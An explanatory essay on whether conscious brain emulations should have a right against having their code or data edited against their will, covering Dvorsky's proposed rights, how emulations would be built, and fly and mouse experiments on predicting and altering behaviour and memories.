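# Whether brain emulations should have a right not to have their source code manipulated against their will

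## What an emulation is and where the proposed right comes from

A brain emulation is a hypothetical mind that would run as software. Its makers would scan a particular brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan, and run the model accurately enough to reproduce what the brain did. If this worked on a human brain, the emulation would remember that person's childhood and hold that person's opinions. Nobody has made a human emulation. If someone did, whoever had practical control of the computer (the operator) could open and change the files that make up the mind.

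In 2013, the writer George Dvorsky, a former board member of the transhumanist organisation Humanity+, proposed seven rights for conscious emulations in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, including "the right to not have one's source code manipulated against their will". The phrase "source code" is loose, because most of what distinguishes one emulated person from another would be data, not program. The word *edit* is more useful because it covers any direct change to the program or the data that does not come about through the emulation's own experience and thought.

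### From a brain to a running program

Cision's *Can software suffer?* (2014) includes a definition of brain emulation by Anders Sandberg, who worked on the subject at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Researchers scan the structure of a particular brain at some resolution and build a software model of its physiology. The model must be faithful enough that, on suitable hardware, it has essentially the same "internal causal structure" as the brain. A program that merely talks like the person does not meet this last requirement.

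Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, make the same distinction using the terms "simulation" and "emulation". A simulation produces the same outputs as its target from the same inputs, by any means, while an emulation does so by implementing the target's causal dynamics at a chosen level of biological detail. An emulation therefore behaves like the original for the same reasons. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It could copy the diarist's style and views convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make one up, because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

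To emulate a brain, researchers first record its activity while the animal or person is alive. They measure which neurons fire and when, and how others respond when an experimenter switches some of them on or off. They then map the brain, which destroys it with present methods. After death, technicians fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices often only tens of nanometres thick, image the slices and trace each neuron from one slice to the next to produce a wiring diagram, or connectome. Modellers turn the diagram into equations that a computer can run, using the earlier recordings to set the values that wiring alone leaves open and to check the result. If a human emulation were made this way, the original person would already be dead.

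An emulated brain would also need a body and an environment to function properly, as Dvorsky points out in the Gizmodo article. The body could be a simulated one in a virtual world or a robot in the real one. Either way, the operator gains a second way to influence the person, through what the person sees and feels, and a right about source code does not obviously cover it.

Software also allows things that biology doesn't, such as starting an emulation several times over, stopping it, deleting it or restoring it from a backup. Sandberg says in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that this "confuses many ethical systems". He imagines an emulation that risks its life, dies, and is restored from a backup without its most recent memories. That would be a partial death, perhaps not as bad as an ordinary one.

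### How far the research has come

Nobody has emulated a mouse, let alone a person. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation. They count a model as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 per cent of the neurons. No team has recorded that share of any animal's neurons at the same time while telling individual neurons apart. The closest attempts cover about 80 per cent of the brain in larval zebrafish and about half the nervous system in *C. elegans*, a tiny worm. Those recordings last minutes or hours, and most are too slow to detect individual firings.

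Mapping is further along. Complete connectomes exist for the worm and for the adult fruit fly. In the mouse, the largest densely reconstructed piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The largest human piece is about the same size, roughly a millionth of a brain. It contains some 16,000 identified cells, and people have fully checked the tracing of 104 of them.

News from 2026 has made the field look more advanced than this. The company Eon Systems connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body, and Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reports that the company plans to attempt a mouse next and eventually a human. In September, a new map of the male fly's brain and central nervous system set off a craze for making virtual flies play video games. The map has over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's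 *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Patrick Mineault (2026) reviewed the demonstrations whose source he could find. Most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and the Beat Saber fly had trained so heavily on one music track that it could not manage others. He concluded that "we have not uploaded flies, virtual fly brains are not conscious".

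But costs are falling quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that proofreading a full mouse connectome would cost $7 billion to $21 billion and that the whole project would take up to 17 years. In January 2026 *Building Brains on a Computer*, an Asimov Press essay by one of the people behind the 2025 report, argued that about five years and $100 million might now be enough. The essay places the first human brain emulation some decades away, probably within its readers' lifetimes.

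That forecast depends on more than cheap brain maps. Randal Koene, a long-standing advocate of emulation, thinks the main difficulty today is turning a connectome into something that works (*From Structure to Self*, 2025). Zanichelli and colleagues agree that nobody can yet infer what neurons do from how they connect. They also expect physical limits to keep researchers from recording every neuron in a mammal's brain for the foreseeable future, so emulation will depend on that inference. Researchers haven't yet solved this problem in a mouse, so "decades" is a guess.

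### Two assumptions

The right is only worth arguing about if a faithful emulation would be conscious, meaning that it would have experiences and not just process information, and would have the moral standing of a person. People dispute both claims, and being conscious wouldn't automatically give an emulation the moral standing of a person.

Those who accept the first are mostly functionalists, who hold that a mental state depends on what the parts of a brain do, not what they are made of, so silicon that did the same job would serve as well. Koene acknowledges that the idea of emulation relies on this view. It seems to be the majority view among people who study the question. In the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the median respondent gave a 90 per cent probability that conscious computer systems are possible in principle, and the most common answer was 100 per cent.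 Emulation was one of the routes respondents had in mind. However, the figure concerns computer systems in general and is not an estimate of the chance that a particular emulation, at a particular level of detail, would feel anything.

Dvorsky collected several doubters in 2017 for Gizmodo's *When Will Robots Deserve Human Rights?*. Lori Marino, a neuroscientist, pointed to a theory that ties sentience to the movement of positively charged ions across cell membranes, which computers lack, though she did not know whether the theory was correct. The philosopher David Chalmers replied that it went well beyond the evidence. Even if this kind of processing were essential, he said, its general structure might be what matters, in which case a computer could reproduce it. Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, believes consciousness is not computational at all.

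Some researchers take an intermediate position, according to *Biostasis*, a 2024 review of research on preserving people for possible revival. They accept that an emulation could have first-person experience but think its components would have to interact physically as the brain's do, which might require neuromorphic hardware (circuits modeled on neurons). If they are right, the same data could be a person on one machine and a program with no experience on another, and nobody could tell whether an edit wronged anyone without knowing what hardware the emulation ran on.

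The lawyer Wesley J. Smith, a critic of transhumanism, denied in March 2012 that anyone could ever owe duties to a manufactured machine, even one containing organic material. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has a narrower doubt about the moral standing of emulations. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he imagines trillions of emulated brains and asks whether ranking them below humans would be mere prejudice. He opposes the irreversible destruction of knowledge, thoughts and perspectives, except possibly by their owner. Deleting the last copy of an emulated brain would violate that principle, but deleting one of several identical copies would not, so a mind that anyone can duplicate may have a different status from one that nobody can. By the same reasoning, an operator who edited an emulation would be wrong to overwrite the only record of a mind but might be excused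 if they kept the old version on a disk, even though the emulation would have to live with the change.

Because it is hard to know whether software can suffer, Sandberg said it would be best to assume that an emulated system could have the same mental processes as whatever it emulates. He made this argument in a talk that the Future of Humanity Institute dates to 15 June 2013 and that Dvorsky reported in Gizmodo. In his 2014 paper he called it the *principle of assuming the most* and added that people should treat the emulation accordingly. Virtual mice, for example, should get virtual painkillers. By the same reasoning, a human emulation should be treated as a human mind should be.

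This principle is a guide to acting while we don't know whether emulations are conscious, and doesn't settle whether they are. It also addresses only one of the two doubts, because it concerns mental properties. Aaronson gives emulations a different status because they can have duplicates, which is a fact about how they are stored. Someone who agrees with him could fully accept Sandberg's principle and still deny that an emulation has the standing of a person.

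The question is therefore whether it would be wrong to edit an emulation against its will if it were conscious and had a person's standing. Much of the ethical literature takes this conditional approach. In *Sims and Vulnerability*, for example, Chomanski (2022) starts from the possibility that emulations have experiences and asks which institutions could protect them. Someone who rejects either assumption can still treat the problem as one about persons whose brains are unusually easy to access.

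### The wording of the right

Dvorsky first presented his rights for machine minds at the Humanity+ Summit at Harvard in June 2010. In the transcript, *When the Turing Test is not enough*, he argues that subjective awareness gives a being moral worth whatever its material, and he calls the opposite view "substrate chauvinism". He then briefly lists the rights, saying that a conscious machine should own and have access to its source code, and that nobody should confine it, experiment on it or shut it down. The New Atlantis (2010) reported from the hall that he had a ten-minute slot and asked that such machines "own and control their own source code".

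Neither account contains the clause about manipulation, though "control" comes close. Dvorsky posted his slides on 18 June as *Slides from my Humanity+ Summit presentation* (2010), with an abstract that mentions brain emulations. In 2013 he attributed the complete list, including the clause, to the 2010 talk. He may well be right, since the clause's absence from the transcript is weak evidence against him. Somebody typed the transcript live, and it is rough enough that he calls for a mixture of "science, ethics and love" where his later article has "law".

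The full clause appears in *When the Turing Test is Not Enough* (Dvorsky, 9 March 2012), which grants seven rights to "qualifying artificial intellects". Smith copied the list that same month to ridicule it. The 2013 article repeats the seven rights almost word for word but gives them to "fully conscious human and human-like emulations". By 2017 the list applied to AIs that pass a threshold of personhood, and two of the rights had been dropped.

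| | 2010 talk (transcript) | 2012 article | 2013 article | 2017 article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the rights | Artificial consciousnesses | Qualifying artificial intellects | Conscious human and human-like emulations | AIs past a personhood threshold |
| No confinement | Yes | – | – | – |
| Ownership of one's source code | Yes | – | – | – |
| No shutdown against one's will | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
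| No experiments | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Access to one's source code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **No manipulation of it against one's will** | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copying, or not copying, oneself | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Privacy of mental states | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-determination | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |

The most important change is the removal of ownership. An emulation whose only protection was title to its own code might sell that title to pay for computing time, and the buyer could then do what it liked with the code. A right against manipulation applies no matter who owns the files. It also fits better with the rest of the 2012 article, in which Dvorsky looks for the moment when "a piece of code or emulated chunk of brain" stops being property.

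The 2013 version is the one that concerns emulations of people, and its other six rights cover gaps left by the clause on manipulation. An operator could stop an emulation for a century without altering its files, and only the right against shutdown would forbid it. The ban on experiments covers someone who torments the emulation through its virtual surroundings without touching its code. Access could let an emulation discover edits that it may not notice from the inside, such as changes to its memories. If the emulation had no say over copying, an operator could leave its code untouched and edit a duplicate. Privacy covers reading the code, which an operator would presumably have to do before making a precise edit. Self-determination, the broadest of the seven, suggests that an emulation may choose to have itself edited, which the words "against their will" already imply.

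In the Gizmodo article, Dvorsky wants to add to the list a right from Sandberg's talk, which would let an emulation run in real time so that it could deal with people outside the computer. He also expects that some restrictions on emulations will be necessary, for instance to stop them from enslaving their own copies.

He offers little support for the clause. He warns that an emulation without legal personhood "could be subject to destructive editing", and he calls for legislation. He argues generally that conscious beings have moral worth and that persons are owed basic rights, but this would support any item on the list equally well, and he gives no separate reason for this one. He does not say who would enforce the right or how, and he does not define manipulation. Nothing in the articles of 2012, 2013 or 2017 settles whether an operator would violate the right by installing a faster version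 of the underlying program without asking the emulation, if every memory and habit stayed exactly as it was.

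## Which parts of an emulation can be altered

Taken literally, Dvorsky's clause covers an operator installing a faster version of the underlying program, since that would change source code in the ordinary sense. It probably doesn't cover an operator deleting an emulation's memories of its parents, because those memories would be stored in data that the program reads.

This split between program and data comes from how modellers build brain simulations. *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) describes a model as a set of state variables, parameters, and rules for how the state changes over time. Separate simulation software takes the model as input and computes what happens next. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), an early roadmap for the field, similarly divides what an emulation needs into a database of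 low-level information about the brain and the local rules that update the brain's state from moment to moment. An operator could also alter the emulation's body, surroundings and computer.

### The program, the brain model and the running state

The *simulator program* is the general code that computes how any modelled neuron or synapse behaves, and it contains nothing about any particular person. For example, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, ran their model of the fruit fly's brain on Brian2, a widely used library for simulating networks of neurons. The developers of such a library or the operator could change it, often for ordinary engineering reasons. Simulated time advances in small steps, and Linssen and Koene note that modellers often choose the step size by rule of thumb. Halving it typically doubles the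 computation. To save money, an operator could lengthen the steps or store the strength of each synapse less precisely, and either change might affect how the whole network behaves.

The emulation might then feel slow or strange without knowing why. If the errors stayed smaller than the brain's natural noise, the emulation would probably notice nothing. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that a model this accurate would be practically indistinguishable from one of the ways the original brain could have developed.

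An emulation is one person and not another because of its *brain model*, the data that record which neurons connect, how strongly, and with what properties. Shiu and colleagues tested how much depends on these data in a simulated fly brain. When they made its sugar-sensing neurons fire 100 times a second, a neuron that helps the fly extend its proboscis (its feeding tube) responded in every run. When they randomly shuffled the connection strengths, without changing the program or the overall mix of strong and weak connections, the neuron responded in only 1 run out of 100.

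Anyone able to write to these files could change them, including technicians with good intentions. Linssen and Koene warn that researchers who missed synapses when reconstructing a brain from its scan could erase or distort memories. A technician who restored the synapses a year later would be editing someone who had lived for a year without those memories. The emulation might not notice the loss, just as people who have forgotten a holiday don't usually feel a gap and may only find out from photographs or friends.

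The *running state* consists of the values that change from moment to moment, such as voltages and chemical levels. Some of a person's current thoughts may exist only in these values. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that a scan of the brain's physical structure would lose working memory, which may depend on ongoing activity, and that the emulation would wake with amnesia for the time just before the scan. They argue that it would probably still be the same person, since people recover from comas and from near-drownings in cold water that temporarily stop the brain's activity. An emulation whose running state was wiped might therefore lose its train of thought and little else.

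The brain's modulating chemicals affect mood, learning and perception, so an operator could cheer up or frighten an emulation by raising the simulated level of one of them, without changing the program or any connections between neurons. The emulation would notice the mood but could easily think it had arisen naturally.

### The body, the surroundings and the computer

In Sandberg and Bostrom's design, a body simulator turns the brain's commands into movement and sends back sensations, while an environment simulator supplies the body's surroundings. The body simulator would also model some of the body's chemistry, so whoever controlled it could make an emulation hungry or thirsty. Sandberg and Bostrom think a sight or a sound would be relatively trivial to add. An emulation that heard a voice couldn't be sure whether it came from somebody in the room or from an operator. Removing signals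 could also do harm. They cite research in which sensory or motor deprivation appeared to impair people's thinking and perception within a few days.

Different people may control an emulation's brain and body. Futurism reported that the brain model in Eon Systems' virtual fly built on the work of Shiu and colleagues, while the body came from a Swiss university. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the body ran in a separate physics engine, and Eon had published the code for the brain model but not the code linking it to the body. If someone built a human emulation this way, whoever maintained the body software could alter what the person saw and felt without access to the brain.

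An emulation's speed is a setting of the whole system and contains no information about the person. The operator would choose it within the limits of the hardware, and Sandberg and Bostrom think early emulations may run more slowly than brains if computing power is scarce. The emulation would find its speed hard to detect from inside. Linssen and Koene explain that the state of a simulation is typically well defined only before and after each jump of simulated time, so a computer that waited an hour between two jumps would compute the same next state as one that waited a microsecond. The emulation could discover a pause by looking at an outside clock or finding that a call had ended, but not if the operator also paused the virtual world and cut off contact with the outside.

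All of this runs on the host hardware, together with software that manages the emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom call this software the "exoself", a word they borrow from the novelist Greg Egan. It would allocate computing power, make backups, collect diagnostics and provide security. Whoever ran it could probably access everything else. For example, they could replace the emulation with an older saved state, which would change both its brain model and its running state without anyone writing code.

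An emulation would probably not notice being moved to another computer if the new machine computes the same results. But if experience requires neuromorphic hardware, moving the emulation to an ordinary computer could end its experience without changing its files or behaviour.

### One neuron silenced in four ways

In an example with invented numbers, a modelled neuron fires when its input exceeds 15 millivolts (mV). Three synapses contribute 6 mV each, for a total of 18 mV, so the neuron fires. An operator could silence the neuron in at least four ways.

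| What the operator does | Voltage | Threshold | What changes | What else it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (the neuron fires) | 18 mV | 15 mV | – | – |
| Weakens each synapse to 4 mV | 12 mV | 15 mV | Brain model | No other synapses |
| Raises the simulator's threshold to 20 mV | 18 mV | 20 mV | Simulator program | Every neuron |
| Resets the voltage to zero at every step, before the program checks it | 0 mV | 15 mV | Running state | No other neuron's voltage |
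| Withholds one of the three inputs | 12 mV | 15 mV | Simulated senses | Anything else that uses the input |

An operator could stop a simulated neuron from firing by weakening synapses, resetting its voltage, or withholding an input. With any of these methods, the neurons further along receive nothing from it. The weakened synapses would stay weak until something strengthened them again. The operator could reset the voltage with a debugging tool, which changes a program's memory while it runs without changing its code, and the neuron could fire again once the tool stopped. To withhold an input, the operator might switch off one signal from the simulated eye.

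Of the four, only raising the threshold literally changes source code. It is also the least precise, because it applies to every neuron at once. Any neuron elsewhere whose input lay between 15 and 20 mV would stop firing too. The emulation would very likely notice this, unless the change left it unable to notice anything.

Real models also contain numbers that apply to every neuron or connection. Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron in the fly model the same resting voltage of −52 mV and the same threshold of −45 mV, so changing the threshold would change it for about 127,400 neurons. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying a value from the wiring data by a single constant, 0.275 mV. *From perception to valence*, a later study of how flies respond to sweetness, kept the published voltages and timings and adjusted only this constant, rescaling some 50 million synapses to control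 how far a taste signal spread through the brain.

A human emulation would probably need neurons that differ more from one another. Mineault explains that a fuller simulation would use each neuron's own threshold and electrical properties. A programmer would presumably store these values as data, so the operator could raise the threshold of one neuron, or of every neuron, to 20 mV without changing any source code. A right over source code would forbid the change only if the programmer had written the thresholds into the program itself. An operator could therefore avoid the right by moving settings out of the program and into a file.

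A right against edits would cover three of the four methods wherever the programmer kept the numbers. It would not cover withholding input, which changes only what reaches the brain through the senses. Whoever defines the right would have to decide whether it should cover that too.

### Learning and being edited

A rule that the brain model must never change would make lasting memory impossible. Neuroscientists think that brains retain memories in the connections between neurons, so forming a lasting memory would slightly change an emulation's brain model. The 2024 fly model kept its connection strengths fixed. Other models include plasticity rules, which Zanichelli and colleagues describe as strengthening or weakening a synapse according to its past activity.

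The wiring also changes. Sandberg and Bostrom cite findings that in adult brains the tiny outgrowths that hold many synapses can change within hours or days, although most remain stable for months. Neurons also grow and retract branches over months. Sandberg and Bostrom thought an emulation meant to run for only a few days could probably do without growing new neurons, but that the remodelling of existing ones was likely to be important for learning. An operator who locked the brain model to protect it would leave the person unable to form lasting memories, which would be a worse injury than many edits.

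Learning and editing differ technically in how a stored value changes. Suppose a synapse has a strength of 6 mV. When the emulation practises the piano, the neurons on both sides of the synapse fire, and the simulator applies its plasticity rule to the old strength and the recent activity to get a new strength of 6.5 mV. An operator could also type in 6.5. Nobody could tell from the number alone which had happened, so any test needs a record of how the value arose, and a right that allows learning has to distinguish changes by their cause.

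Operators could change the plasticity rule, which governs how an emulation learns. This would not immediately change its memories, but it would learn differently from then on. If operators planted a false memory and removed it a month later by restoring the old numbers, they would not undo the conclusions the emulation had drawn from it during that month.

One of the virtual flies of September 2026 is a borderline case. The software engineer Alex Wormuth connected the new fly map to the video game Doom by feeding each frame to the model's sensory neurons. Leong (2026) reports in *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* that the simulation sent a pulse to two dopamine-releasing cells whenever the fly took damage. The Russian games site PlayGround.ru adds, in *Муху-дрозофилу научили играть в DOOM*, that the pulses changed the strength of nearly 4,200 connections in the part of the brain where real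 flies form conditioned reflexes. Wormuth warned that he had no evidence that the fly learned to survive longer.

The pulse was an edit, because it acted directly on the running state. The changes in connection strength that followed resembled learning, because the model computed them from its own activity. If Mineault is right that the fly isn't conscious, nobody needs to worry about it, but someone could treat an emulated person the same way. An operator might trigger an emulation's reward signals whenever the emulation saw a certain politician. The emulation would come to like the politician through ordinary learning, and would probably think of the preference as its own.

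### How exposed an emulation would be

In a passage that Chomanski quotes from *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) warns that anybody with access to the system could erase or change an emulation's software, data and mental states. The emulation's body would not be self-contained, and its survival would depend on hardware it might not control. Some violations, such as illicit copying, could also go undetected.

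Copying is hard to detect because reading a file doesn't change it. The original emulation's thoughts would continue unaffected, while the copy began a separate life on someone else's computer. Neither copying nor erasing requires understanding the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom think it entirely possible to know all of a brain's parts and how they interact without understanding how they produce intelligence. An operator could therefore run, copy or delete a person without knowing how to interpret their files, but changing one chosen belief would be much harder.

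Anyone can download a map of a fly's brain, and virtual flies have become a craze. Users made one dance to the Village People and another parallel park a car. The developer who taught the fly to park said the aim was to find out "what's the dumbest thing we can make it do", according to *From dancing to playing poker* (2026), a New York Times story carried by Business Standard. In the same story, the Princeton researcher Arie Matsliah pointed out that AI coding tools now let people create such simulations with a few simple prompts. If the files of a human emulation leaked, people might not need much skill to run it.

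The risk of alteration depends heavily on who has access, though. An emulation that owned its computer and held the passwords would be less exposed than one that rented space from a company, provided the passwords worked. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) thought the technology's risks were closely tied to the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. Developing emulation openly would make it safer if operators could keep the computers secure, but might make it more dangerous if insecurity was deep and unavoidable. They tentatively favoured the more hopeful view.

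Other people can change a biological brain too, but less directly. A drug travels through the blood and acts wherever it finds suitable receptors. A surgeon has to open the skull. A persuader has to overcome the judgement of a listener who can usually walk away. According to Sandberg and Bostrom, the nervous system also seems relatively insensitive to everyday electric fields, so living near a power line shouldn't alter anyone's memories.

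Researchers can control selected neurons in a living animal, but this takes far more work than changing numbers in a file. To check the fly model's predictions for 106 types of neuron, Shiu and colleagues bred flies with a light-sensitive channel in the chosen neurons. They shone light on ten flies for each type and watched whether they extended the proboscis. In the model, they could activate the same types of neuron without breeding any flies.

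Chomanski imagines an implant, hidden in a biological person's body, that would leave them similarly exposed. Whoever holds the controls could alter the person's personality, intelligence and moods from a distance, or kill them by pressing a button. Chomanski also quotes the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, who say that the manager of a simulated world could go back to a save point and change the past, which the implant would not allow.

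## How precisely a mind could be edited

An operator who can open an emulation's files still has to know what to change. Suppose a company wants an emulated accountant to stop thinking about joining a competitor. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections between neurons, so the accountant's brain model would contain at least that many numbers, and none would be labelled. The connections behind the wish to leave may also help the accountant recognise a friend or add up figures.

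Cruder edits need less knowledge. Anyone with a pharmacology textbook could guess which simulated chemical to raise to make the emulated accountant calmer. Ignorance of the brain would therefore give an emulation little protection against crude edits, even if it prevented more precise ones.

### Whether brains are too tangled to edit

Some writers on the risks of emulation have argued that emulations would be harder to manipulate than designed AI systems because brains are messy. A designer can put a program's goals in one place and record where they are, but brains evolved, so nobody has such a record for them.

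In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Shulman (2010) imagines operators changing the emulation software to mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. He expects that most of these changes would leave the emulation cognitively impaired or mentally ill. But a few might make it more productive, and the operators could delete the failures and keep the successes without understanding why they worked.

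The economist Robin Hanson, replying to Shulman in the Overcoming Bias post *Shulman On Superorgs*, thought it far from obvious that anyone could easily separate a large mind's values from the rest of it. He also pointed out that genetic and cultural evolution had long shaped people to fit into loyal teams, so making a mind even more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. By this reasoning, an accountant edited to stop thinking of leaving may be worse at accounting, which might deter an employer from making the edit but not a kidnapper who only wanted a password.

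Neither of them had experiments to go on. The nearest evidence comes from flies and mice.

### Predicting the effect of a change in a fly

Shiu and colleagues came close to testing whether someone with a wiring diagram can predict what a change will do. They compared 106 types of neuron in their model and in live flies. With the modelled neurons firing 50 times a second, the model predicted that 11 types would make a fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would have no effect, but 4 of them also made flies extend it. The predictions were therefore correct for 101 of the 106 types, or 95 per cent.

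This result is less impressive than it sounds, because most of these neurons have nothing to do with lifting the proboscis. Answering "no effect" every time would have been right for 92 of the 106 types, or 87 per cent. The model's performance on the 14 types that did have an effect is more informative, and it identified 10 of them. Of all 164 predictions the team could test, 91 per cent were right, or 84 per cent excluding this set of 106.

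The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e would suppress feeding, although researchers had suggested that they helped attract flies to mildly salty food. When the team switched these neurons on in live flies, the flies extended the proboscis less often towards weak sugar but kept responding to strong sugar, as predicted. So an operator might learn from a brain model which neurons to change before anyone had worked it out in a living brain.

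The model did badly where the brain's modulating chemicals matter. A cell type called Usnea strongly affects feeding in live flies, but the model did not predict this, probably because Usnea works through neuropeptides, which the model leaves out. It also leaves out internal states, such as hunger. Someone who wanted to change a mood or an attachment would need to get these right.

Redundancy is another obstacle. Silencing a single neuron generally had the most effect when the sugar signal was weak. When the signal was strong, other neurons seemed to make up for the silenced one. In the same way, a conviction that somebody holds for many reasons might survive the loss of a few cells.

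Later work on flies has mostly studied simple behaviour. Sapkal and colleagues used the same model to identify neurons that regulate walking. *A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture* (Calle-Schuler, Santana-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) traces the wiring that directs a fly's grooming to the part of its head that was touched. For reflexes like these, researchers know where the signal enters the brain and which movement to look for. Nobody knows the equivalent for a loyalty, and two people with the same loyalty probably wouldn't store it in the same cells.

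### Changing what a mouse has learned

Experiments on mice come closer, because they alter something the animal has learned. *Identification and optogenetic manipulation of memory engrams in the hippocampus* (Ramirez, Tonegawa and Liu, 2014) describes mice whose neurons make a light-sensitive protein when active, but only while the mouse's food lacks the antibiotic doxycycline. The researchers withdraw the drug, let the mouse have one experience, then restore the drug. From then on, light from a fibre in the brain switches on the cells that were active during that experience. In the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus, being in a particular place activates only 2 to 6 per cent of the cells.

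To create a false memory, the team let mice explore one box and tagged the cells that were active. They then put the mice in a second box and gave them electric shocks while using light to reactivate the tagged cells. Back in the first box, the mice froze in fear, although they had never been shocked there. They showed little fear of a third box, so the edit had not simply made them more fearful in general. As a side effect, they were less afraid of the second box than mice that had received the shocks without the reactivation.

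The method depended heavily on choosing the right cells. It failed in CA1, a neighbouring region of the hippocampus where a single place activates 40 to 70 per cent of cells. Activating so many at once may not represent any particular place.

*Bidirectional switch of the valence associated with a hippocampal contextual memory engram* (Redondo, Kim and colleagues, 2014) reports switching the emotion tied to a memory in mice from fear to attraction, and the reverse. The researchers shocked male mice in a box and tagged the cells that were active at the time. Four days later, they used light to reactivate those cells for 12 minutes while each mouse was with two females. Light that had previously driven the mice away from part of a test chamber now attracted them to it. When the mice returned to the original box, they froze less than before, although they had not been there since the shocks.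 The switch worked in the dentate gyrus but failed in the amygdala, where the researchers think individual cells are hardwired for either fear or reward.

Vetere, Tran and colleagues (2019), in *Memory formation in the absence of experience*, created memories in mice without the corresponding experience. They stimulated a spot in the smell system that normally responds to the chemical acetophenone, and at the same time stimulated one of two inputs to a region involved in motivation. One input carries aversion and the other reward. The mice later avoided or preferred acetophenone, depending on which input was stimulated, though they had never smelled it before. The groups were small, with 12 mice receiving the paired stimulation in the aversion test and 10 in the reward test, compared with 8 and 10 mice that received the two kinds of stimulation separately.

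Researchers have since altered older memories too. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development* (2023), they tagged the cells that held mice's memory of a box they had explored at 17 days old. At 63 days, they reactivated those cells while shocking the mice somewhere else, and the mice became afraid of the box. *Reactivating hippocampal-mediated memories during reconsolidation to disrupt fear* (2022) showed that reactivating a pleasant memory while a mouse recalled a frightening one weakened the fear. Reactivating a dull memory of the home cage did not weaken it.

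*Dentate Gyrus Engrams in Fear and Reward* (Colón, Famuyide and Eisch, 2026) lists several dozen experiments on memory cells in this region up to January 2026, most of them about fear. The false-memory and switching experiments change whether a place or smell seems good or bad. Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge that they made their false memory by joining an existing memory to a shock, not from scratch. They also didn't know whether the mouse remembered an event or had only learned to be afraid.

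A belief contains more than this. If someone attached dread to the thought of resigning, the accountant would still know why the other job was better, and might resign anyway or invent reasons to stay. But the dread might be enough for a company that wanted to keep its accountant.

The technique would also be easier to use on an emulation. It identifies cells by when they were active, so no one has to work out what they represent. An operator could record every neuron that fired while the accountant read a job advertisement, then fire the same neurons while simulating the chemistry of fear.

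### Testing edits on copies

Even without a theory of the brain, an operator could start a copy from a saved state, change something, test the result and keep the best version. Shulman describes doing this over many generations, with thousands or millions of copies in each.

Suppose the operator has 1,000 edits that might make the accountant more loyal and wants to test each on a separate copy for one hour of that copy's own time. At 100 times human speed, each test takes 36 seconds. One computer running one copy at a time would finish in 10 hours, and 1,000 such computers would finish in 36 seconds. The operator could then apply the best edit to the accountant and discard all 1,000 copies, each of whom had lived for an hour with an altered mind.

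The numbers grow quickly if edits work only in combination or if the operator needs longer tests.

| What the operator tests | Copies | Time on one computer | Time on 1,000 computers | Total time the copies live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 edits for an hour each | 1,000 | 10 hours | 36 seconds | 42 days |
| Every pair of those edits for an hour each | 499,500 | 208 days | 5 hours | 57 years |
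| 1,000 edits for a year each | 1,000 | 10 years | 3.7 days | 1,000 years |

The search would be hopeless if the operator changed connections one at a time at random, since most single changes would probably have no visible effect. It becomes more practical if the operator tries changes that are likely to have an effect, such as simulating drugs, adjusting settings that affect every neuron, or using the technique from the mouse experiments.

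Some useless edits would pass the test by chance. If one of the 1,000 edits works and 1 per cent of the others pass, the operator would have about 11 promising edits, 10 of them useless. Retesting those 11 on fresh copies would take another 36 seconds if the operator had enough computers.

Choosing the test would be harder. A copy that is pleasant during an hour-long test may not stay loyal over the following year, and a clever copy might guess what the operator wants to hear. Shulman suggests exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software. The copies would be at a disadvantage because each would start from the same saved state with no memory of earlier tests, while the operator could remember them all.

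*Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) warns that attackers could experiment on exact copies of a mind to find its psychological weaknesses, perfect an attack, then use it on every copy. An edit that works on one copy should work on any other in the same state, because their files are identical. It might work less well on copies that have since led different lives. Shulman expects some methods to depend on the quirks of the person they were tried on and others to work on unrelated emulations, so an emulation could be vulnerable to an edit developed on strangers.

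An attacker might be able to manipulate an emulation without editing it. With one stolen copy, the attacker could rehearse the same conversation thousands of times, resetting the copy after each failure, and then try the most successful version on the original. The original's files would change only through its own listening and thinking, so a right against edits would not cover this kind of manipulation.

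### Why employers and states might want edits

Shulman expects competition to push wages for emulated workers down to roughly the cost of running them. Even a modest gain in productivity could then let one line of workers outbid the others for computers. Rival firms might have to adopt an alteration that raised output to survive, even if it also increased the risk of insanity or changed the workers' values.

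Employers would also benefit from workers who didn't mind being deleted. Shulman imagines saving a worker's state when they are rested and alert, starting a copy whenever a short task comes in, and deleting it afterwards. He thinks this might raise output severalfold on quick tasks. Most people would object to being a copy that is soon deleted, so firms would favour what he calls superorganisms, groups of copies willing to sacrifice themselves for a shared aim.

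A firm could get such workers without editing anybody's loyalties. In Shulman's account, it could choose a person who already had suitable values, test copies of that person thoroughly, and replace each one with a fresh copy before its opinions could drift.

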